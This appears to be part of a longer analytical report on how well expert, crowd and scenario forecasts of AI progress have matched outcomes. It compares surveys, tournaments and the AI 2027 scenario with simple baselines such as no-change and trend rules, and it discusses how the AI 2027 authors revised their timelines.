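Fewer milestones arrived than the researchers had forecast, but both totals are well within the range that chance would produce. The test was weak, however, because even zero milestones would have been consistent with the 2019 survey's forecasts, so no result from that survey could have shown that the researchers were too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention any correlation between milestones in the simulation. Allowing for correlation would widen the ranges and make the forecasts even harder to reject.

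The 95% ranges are the better guide to this question, because the published p-values (0.95 for 2016 and 0.84 for 2019) don't help answer it. They give the share of simulations with at least as many successes as actually occurred, so they could be small only if progress had been faster than forecast. The 2016 p-value labelled two-sided is the same number, because a count can't be negative.

A total also doesn't show whether the researchers expected the right milestones. The two that arrived were superhuman poker, in July 2019, and beating the human benchmark on Atari games, in March 2020. The 2016 respondents had put the 50% dates at mid-2021 and late 2033. These two alone suggest that the researchers were too pessimistic, while the full count suggests they were slightly too optimistic. The results can differ because the milestones that arrive first are bound to include many that came earlier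 than expected.

Even the total of two is disputed. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as reached, but Levermore judged a year later that it had not been. The count is also limited to public achievements, while the 2016 respondents forecast when milestones would be feasible. This could make sound forecasts look too optimistic. In the 2019 survey, respondents instead forecast when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which removed the mismatch.

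Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the researchers' forecasts with a statistical baseline. The simplest baseline, a no-change forecast of zero, would have been off by 2 on the 2016 survey's total, and the researchers were off by 1.92.

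## How expert forecasts have scored against simple statistical rules

The most direct comparison between experts and statistical baselines comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. Participants gave probabilities but did not have to write or weight scenarios, so the results test expert judgment about dated outcomes and bear only indirectly on scenario priors. The same is true of the other panels and surveys scored since.

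The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (September 2025) found that individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

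Expertise did make some difference. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. But among tournament participants, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field scored nearly the same. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

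For someone building a prior, the gap between the individuals and their median is the most useful of these results. Taking a median cancels errors that point in different directions, so a panel's probability deserves more trust than one expert's, even if the expert is well chosen. But a median can't cancel a shared error, such as the one the participants made on AI.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
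|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes happened. If the benchmark figures are the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% over many such questions, because results would fall above and below their median forecasts equally often. Both groups were far below that. On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores work out to 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists, hardly better than the 1 that a literal no-change forecast would get.

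The specialists did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. The same few laboratories and methods produced all four results, so they are not independent. Treated as a single piece of evidence, they favour the specialists by a factor of about 2.8, so someone who started out undecided between the two groups should end up about 74% confident in the specialists. If the outcomes were independent, the factor would be about 65, enough to settle which group to trust on AI.

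### Why no change can win overall and lose on AI

The institute attributes the success of the simple rules partly to the mix of questions. Many concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. For example, the median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so a forecast of zero would have been far closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50.

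Suppose a forecaster gives each of 38 yes-or-no events a 25% chance, and four of them happen, all in AI. The no-change rule wins on average, with a Brier score of 0.105 against the forecaster's 0.115. The forecaster does better on the four AI events, scoring 0.56 against the rule's 1, but slightly worse on each of the other 34, scoring 0.06 against 0.

So the experts' overall defeat is weak evidence about whether AI experts can beat a no-change rule on AI. It also doesn't show that they can beat a trend extrapolation, which at least allows for progress.

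The climate questions also make the specialists' lead on AI harder to interpret. In both fields, the specialists expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture and hydrogen. The AI specialists may have known more about AI, or specialists in any technology may tend to expect a lot of progress in it, and AI was the field where a lot occurred. Four correlated AI outcomes are too few to tell these explanations apart.

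Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, checked some of the same forecasts two years earlier. He had been commissioning yearly forecasts for MATH and MMLU since 2021. For mid-2022, the forecasters predicted a record of 12.7% on MATH, and the actual record was 50.3%. Google's Minerva accounted for nearly all of the rise, taking the record from 7% to 50% that summer. The forecasters missed by about 38 percentage points, and a no-change forecast would have missed by about 43. A trend line would have done little better than the no-change forecast, because scores had barely risen before Minerva.

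The tournament's superforecasters underestimated the same jump. In their first round of answers, mostly submitted around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024. By June 2023 the record was already 69.6%. They raised their forecasts by the final round, but Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, still ranked them behind the tournament's AI specialists. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd above both groups, about level with Steinhardt's own forecasts, and ranked the commissioned forecasters from the platform Hypermind last.

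The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its participants against Metaculus's forecasts for 2024. Those forecasts gave a 50% chance that the MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the specialists'. This test was indirect, but the outcomes later supported it. Both groups had given too little probability to the actual MMLU result, and the superforecasters had given it much less than the specialists.

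### Crowd forecasts against Laplace's rule

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a larger comparison, based on data that the forecaster Vasco Grilo collected on 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus forecasts scored much better than Laplace's rule on both sets, and their advantage on the AI questions (0.88) was about 70% of their advantage on all questions (1.25). Alexander suggests that the advantage may be smaller on AI because AI is harder to forecast, because Metaculus chooses harder questions about it, or because the site's users know other subjects better.

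This is the only one of these comparisons that uses the kind of baseline available for the foundation's prize, where there is no score to extrapolate. Human judgment scored better than Laplace's rule, but the rule needs a run of comparable trials, and many of the questions had almost none. One asked whether Google or DeepMind would release an interface to a large language model before April. A product launch has no such run of trials, and anyone who had read the news that month had a large advantage over the rule.

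Metaculus also reported that its AI forecasts robustly outperformed naive baselines, though the baseline for yes-or-no questions was only a constant 50% forecast. A platform's good overall record doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular subject. A study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found that forecasts generally matched outcomes across 12 domains but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*.

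### Forecasts for 2025

The best benchmark forecasts so far came from a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress. Around the end of 2024, it asked people to forecast several results for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Most read its newsletter or followed it on X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

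Four of the five benchmarks are scored in percentages. OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores while the survey was open, so the table gives the scores before and after. "Miss" is the distance from the final score in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Starting score (after o3) | Median forecast | Final score | Median's miss | No-change miss (after o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 25.9 (9.2) |
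| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 47.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 38.7 (16.7) |
| Average | | | | 10.1 | 39.9 (30.3) |

The median forecast missed by about 10 points on average, while a no-change forecast would have missed by about 40, or about 30 using the scores after o3. These misses are calculated from Epoch AI's figures, but Epoch AI did not publish them itself. They compare single numbers and ignore how uncertain each forecaster was. The fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored on a scale where human experts' work gets 1. The best system started at about 0.6, the median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13.

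Some of this success is less solid than it looks. The FrontierMath forecast, which was almost exactly right, combined people who answered before and after o3 appeared. The earlier group's median was around 30% below the final score and the later group's was about 10% above it, so the errors partly offset each other. OpenAI also measured o3's starting score, while Epoch AI, whose own best result for o3 was 18.7%, measured the final one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a forecaster who knew about o3 and assumed no further progress would have come within about two points of the crowd's accuracy.

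OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores don't measure quite the same thing.

Assuming no change is also a weak baseline for AI over a whole year, and nobody has published a trend forecast for the same benchmarks. It isn't obvious that a trend forecast would have scored better. FrontierMath was about a month old when o3 raised the record from 2% to around 25%, and a line through those points would have been almost vertical. Epoch AI's analyst had expected well over 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was reasonable, partly because of simulations based on the little data available. The crowd's forecast of 40% was much better. On Cybench, some people who explained their low forecasts hadn't extrapolated from the existing scores, and doing so might have raised their forecasts.

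More than a third of the participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for both RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average was 81%, close to the intended 80%, but it rests on five results, because all the ranges for a given benchmark are checked against the same number.

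Survey respondents who expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, though the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). The scores therefore don't support the explanation that respondents did well only because they believed in fast progress and 2025 was a fast year.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

The forecasts were less accurate outside benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. If the forecasters had applied the same growth rate to that figure, their median forecast would have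 been about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains about 40% of the error.

The rest came from growth itself. Many of those who explained their answers were extending growth of two to three times a year, which is effectively a trend forecast. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, so both their forecasts and the trend were too low. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the actual value, the worst result in the survey.

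On one question, predicting no change would have been clearly more accurate than the median forecast. The AI Digest asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Some people had expected job losses and safety concerns to push it above 5%.

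The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question can't be scored. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, far better than the no-change rule's score of 1 but slightly worse than the score from forecasting 50% each time. The three outcomes depended on one company's decisions, so they are closer to one test than to three independent ones.

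### LEAP's early outcomes

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is too new for most of its forecasts to have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute has commented on a few results but doesn't appear to have published an accuracy report for the panel. The fullest comparison is an informal one by the writer Benjamin Todd, a panelist who joined in August 2025 and chose which questions to discuss.

Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the panel underestimated the pace of progress on nearly everything that could be checked by October 2026. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. The record score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2026,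 but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

The result for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, looks even worse for the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025.

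A reader commented under the institute's post that the jump was less dramatic than it sounds because the test had only 15 hard problems. When the panelists answered, the best four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a forecast of 14% meant the best model would solve two.

The panel's forecast for METR's time horizons can be compared with a trend. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what length of software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert, and the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR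 added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the institute noted had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so almost all of the expected progress had happened with more than seven months left in the year.

METR's older measure, the length of task that AI completes half the time, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A trend rule that applies this long-run rate to the 80% measure turns 1.5 hours in April into 3.4 hours at the end of December, which is exactly the experts' median. With the 40% faster growth that Epoch AI found from October 2024, the rule gives 4.8 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours. Whether or not the experts did this calculation, they made the same mistake as an analyst who fits a trend to too many old years. Todd explains the early forecasts in general in much the same way. It was unclear in 2025 whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often aimed halfway between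 the two rates.

Todd also admits having treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although on a log-odds scale it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd checked these forecasts before their deadlines, which makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. This bias is unlikely to explain the FrontierMath result, because the record had reached 94% with more than three years left before Todd expected it to reach 97%, but it could matter where results are closer. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may still prove too high. Todd also agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment so far, so a rule predicting no change did well on those measures.

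Some predictions were too fast. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimate that progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario.

### Researchers' hits and misses

The 2016 survey of AI researchers seemed accurate for several years. Its median forecasts for 32 narrow tasks had a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.31 for a rule of always forecasting that no task would become feasible. Alexander graded the milestones separately in 2023 and found that six had come earlier than the experts' median date and six had come later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range. They had been almost certain that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

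AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers. This time, Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and none that came later. This count proves little because the survey was only about a year old, so hardly any milestone had had time to be late. There is stronger evidence of miscalibration in the fact that eight of the nine arrived when the experts gave them less than a 10% chance of having done so. At most 32 milestones could have had such low chances, so well-calibrated forecasts would have produced about three such surprises. Even the eight are weaker evidence than they seem, since ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, accounted for five milestones. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

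AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey began. A poker program had beaten champions in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. The no-change rule would have been right on that question, while the experts didn't know what AI could already do. The correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks that AI reached was also only 0.1 to 0.2.

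Alexander suggests that many respondents were choosing a number of years that felt right for a hard problem, and that this number changes little over time. Someone who says "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 about something that happens in 2023 is off by one year the first time and five years the second. The data partly support this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical median date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if the researchers had repeated the same number of years. If they had learned nothing new and kept their original dates, it wouldn't have moved at all.

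The researcher's prediction that somebody will win the foundation's prize "in two years" carries little information if the researcher also said "in two years" two years ago, so an interviewer should ask what the researcher predicted then.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In 2016, researchers' median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066. By 2022, the median was 2037. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. Their median, as Todd reports it, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

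The researchers' median of 2054 means a 50% chance in 30 years, which implies about 4% by September 2026 if the chance per year was constant. LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025. The median expert in that survey, by Murphy and colleagues, gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. On the same assumption, that implies about 7% by September 2026. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

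A base rate would have done no better than the experts. Davidson's class of notable conjectures gives each one about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in its first year. With six Millennium problems still open, that implies about a 6% chance that people or machines would solve at least one over the same 21 months. A single event with a 6% chance would not discredit a forecaster. But bad luck is a poor explanation here, because hundreds of further solutions followed within weeks, and both the experts and the base rate relied on a past in which only people solved such problems. Some forecasters did expect rapid progress in mathematics, including Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

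### When forecasters reasoned from causes

None of these forecasters built a scenario prior, but some wrote down causes as well as numbers, so their reasoning can be checked. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast for MATH comes closest to a worked example. Steinhardt listed several ways systems might improve over the next year, estimated how much each could add, and judged that a total gain of 14 percentage points was easy to imagine. The actual gain was 18 points, and the result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution.

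The list was less accurate than the forecast. Steinhardt had expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, but most did. The list also left out an important one, that larger models would learn from more data, and didn't allow for a step backwards, which happened when the record-setting system was trained on far less specialised mathematical text than Minerva. Steinhardt concluded that forecasters should leave room for "other" causes. A scenario prior does this by including a "none of these" option, which it would have needed here even though an expert wrote the list.

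The Cybench forecasts show how a plausible causal argument can mislead forecasters. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts argued that laboratories would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest dangerous hacking abilities and invite scrutiny. This argument probably contributed to the largest miss on the four percentage benchmarks. A scenario prior would give it a weight, alongside another scenario in which laboratories report their scores as usual. To write down that weight, forecasters would at least have had to ask how often laboratories had withheld good results before.

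On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, forecasters mostly considered the wrong route to OpenAI's "high" rating. A model could reach that rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to somebody with only basic training. Many respondents argued that a truly new threat would be hard to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the second route was enough for a model to reach the rating, an outcome forecasters had given a 30% chance. Experiments on unpacking found that listing routes separately can inflate a probability, but here it would have helped.

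The forecaster with a 31% chance on the prize might take this as a reason to give the fast scenario more weight. That reason is strongest if laboratories are working on the test and their practice scores are rising, because the experts' worst underestimates were on problems of that kind. But the prize has gone unclaimed for ten years, and in the slow scenario laboratories lose interest. In both 2016 and 2022, researchers expected Angry Birds to be among the earliest milestones reached, but nobody had reached it when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023.

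## AI 2027: a published scenario checked against events

The panelists gave numbers, mostly with little explanation, whereas *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes its numbers in a long narrative. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors describe how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research. They give dates for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and much else. They assign no weights to alternative scenarios, so *AI 2027* isn't a scenario prior, but it does show how well one detailed causal account can predict dates.

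### One story, written twice

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then scrapped it and wrote it all again. The team drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. After finishing one ending, in which the race between companies continues, they wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

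The second of AI 2027's two endings exists to show how things could go better, so the pair isn't a prior with half the weight on each. Writing the scenario in order makes each period follow from the last, which helps expose missing steps. But the team had to choose one continuation each time and one date for each event. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

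The same post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, this means about a 20% chance that events would move at least this fast. A forecaster could use 20% as the scenario's weight in a mixture, which is also the weight that the forecaster gave the fast scenario for the prize.

Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The team cites it as a surprising success but admits it got many things wrong. Without a count of the misses, the 2021 scenario is weak evidence about how far to trust AI 2027.

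### Grading by pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction they estimated a *pace multiplier*, which is 1 if events are on schedule, 2 if they are moving twice as fast and 0.5 if half as fast. If the researcher expected the self-checking fix in 12 months and it took 18, the multiplier is 12/18, or 0.67. If everything else slips in proportion, the winner predicted for two years from now will arrive in three years.

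OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The predicted wait was two to three months and the actual wait was at least six months. Dividing the predicted wait by the actual wait gives a multiplier of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the exact dates used.

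The accuracy of the other predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, the software-fixing benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Computing power grew mostly on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion in the scenario.

In aggregate, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at roughly 65% of what they had predicted. They then used it to move the scenario's later dates. If an event was due $m$ months after publication and the multiplier is $r$, the new date is

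$$\frac{m}{r}$$

months after publication. The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. After a correction for this, their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

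Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's qualitative claims to be on pace. Some of these were easy, such as a description of how companies train a model to follow written principles, which they concede was already true at publication. A harder claim, that OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, was wrong by their estimate, which puts the real lead at zero to two months.

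### What the 65% depends on

The 65% comes from averaging categories, and different ways of averaging them give 58% to 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do. This reason is sensible, but the choice changes the dates. A multiplier of 58% moves the scenario's start of 2027 to April 2028, while 84% moves it to May 2027.

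A single prediction can have two multipliers. The published graph of how METR's coding time horizon would grow in the AI 2027 scenario contained an error. The horizon for 80% success was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace the model actually implied. An outside grader would normally use the forecast that readers saw, but the corrected figure is more useful for judging the model, so it makes sense to report both, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did.

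Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up AI software research, and after AI 2027 was published, the authors lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. They graded this as behind schedule, which is fair, but much of the gap comes from the mistaken starting estimate and is little evidence about the rate of change since.

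A pace multiplier is also not a proper score. It doesn't account for how confident the forecasters were, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Predictions with multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 average to a perfect 1, although both were badly off. A forecaster could also get a higher multiplier by predicting slower progress.

A pace of 65% of the scenario's does not mean that the authors were overconfident. If the scenario was at the 80th percentile for speed, events should have been slower four times out of five. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implied a pace of 69%, since the scenario's date was 27 months from publication and his median was 39, counting to the middle of each year. The measured pace was therefore close to what he expected, and faster than expected by colleagues whose medians were in the early 2030s.

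By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. But the AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, had removed some predictions from the set: the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-Bench Verified, which had scored poorly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping old predictions is reasonable if the aim is to measure current speed, but some of the apparent acceleration since February could come from the change in the list.

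The largest error in August was in public salience, which the team had measured with a survey that showed no increase. The team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more salient than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who are interested in it, so the survey deserves more trust than their impressions. One author agreed about the survey but thought that the category perhaps shouldn't count towards the pace, because public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have raised the multiplier and brought the forecast dates forward. The argument may be right, but it is less convincing because it was made after the result was known.

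### Outside checks

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written in autumn 2025, concluded that reality was about one month behind the scenario, because every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. A month is a sizeable delay so soon after publication. Five months of predicted progress took six, a multiplier of 0.83, which is closer to the 65% from the authors' own grading than "one month behind" suggests. The review was also lenient, as the record on SWE-Bench Verified was still below 85% at the end of the year.

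The largest outside effort to check the scenario is a website that tracks 53 predictions. Its maker, who works on AI transformation in Hamburg, described the results in *AI 2027 Tracker* after about a year.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's headline figure is 51%, with 27 of the 53 predictions confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the nine that nobody can test yet raises the share to 61%, and also excluding the 13 marked "emerging" raises it to 87%. Only four predictions are marked as behind, but the tracker's maker writes that most of the capability predictions are running late, so many of the "emerging" ones are probably late too.

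The tracker measures something different from the authors' multiplier, but the two aren't fully independent, because the tracker's maker calibrates some verdicts against the AI Futures Project's grading. AI agents gather the evidence each week, and the maker approves every change of status. The tracker found that the predicted risks were arriving before the predicted capabilities. For example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities on its own, about a year before the corresponding event in the scenario. Neither an average across all 53 predictions nor a single multiplier would show this pattern.

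Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is harder to grade by pace because some of its main claims are about direction, which a multiplier can't measure. Investment in AI has grown faster than Aschenbrenner projected. Aschenbrenner also predicted that open models would fade and American companies would keep a lasting lead. That has been wrong so far, as open models are only months behind the best proprietary ones.

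### Revising the dates

The authors have also revised their forecasts in public, which makes them a good case for studying how people update. Their timelines lengthened over 2025 and then shortened in 2026. The table gives the median dates for reaching the *Automated Coder* milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

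| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates come partly from the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Its central quantity is *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with software improvements. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

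Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They added newly tested models and switched to METR's updated set of tasks. They also concluded that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from their earlier median of 5.5. These changes mostly follow from data, though choosing a doubling time required some judgement. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

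That last change, a threefold cut, removes about 1.6 doublings, which is a little over six months at four months per doubling, or less if the doublings are getting shorter. His median moved by about 18 months in total, so up to a third of the revision could come from one person's impression of one model. The revision could still be right, but a reader who sees a simulation's output might not expect it to depend on such an impression.

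By August the team had two more ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on company revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In their simplest version of the uplift method, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If the uplift is $u$ today, doubles its excess over one every $d$ months and has to reach $U$, the wait in months is

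$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess above 1. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach the required level in May 2028.

| Change to one input | New date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
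| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

All these alternatives have some support. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from the same kind of staff survey, corrected for an unusually strong model. The requirement of 32 is the median in the full model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower. The formula is exact, so nearly all the uncertainty is in its inputs.

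All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and those inputs feed into one model. The team also acknowledges that it may have been biased towards confirming its existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before settling on his uplift inputs.

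The authors then adjusted the model's results by judgement. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier to reflect progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his later to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. These adjustments serve roughly the same purpose as a "none of these" option in a scenario prior.

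Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th-percentile range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. They had worked together for years, used the same model and seen nearly the same evidence. When a reader pointed out that their forecasts weren't converging, one of the authors called this "somewhat concerning". I think the gap mostly shows how little the available evidence constrains the slow end of the distribution.

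The team also changed what the dates mean. Until August, some of the authors had assumed that governments wouldn't slow AI down, although the accompanying material implied that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown. They have now agreed to forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as technically possible. The new definition is clearer, but it makes the August dates harder to compare with earlier ones.

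### METR's estimate and the November forecast

The biggest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

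The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

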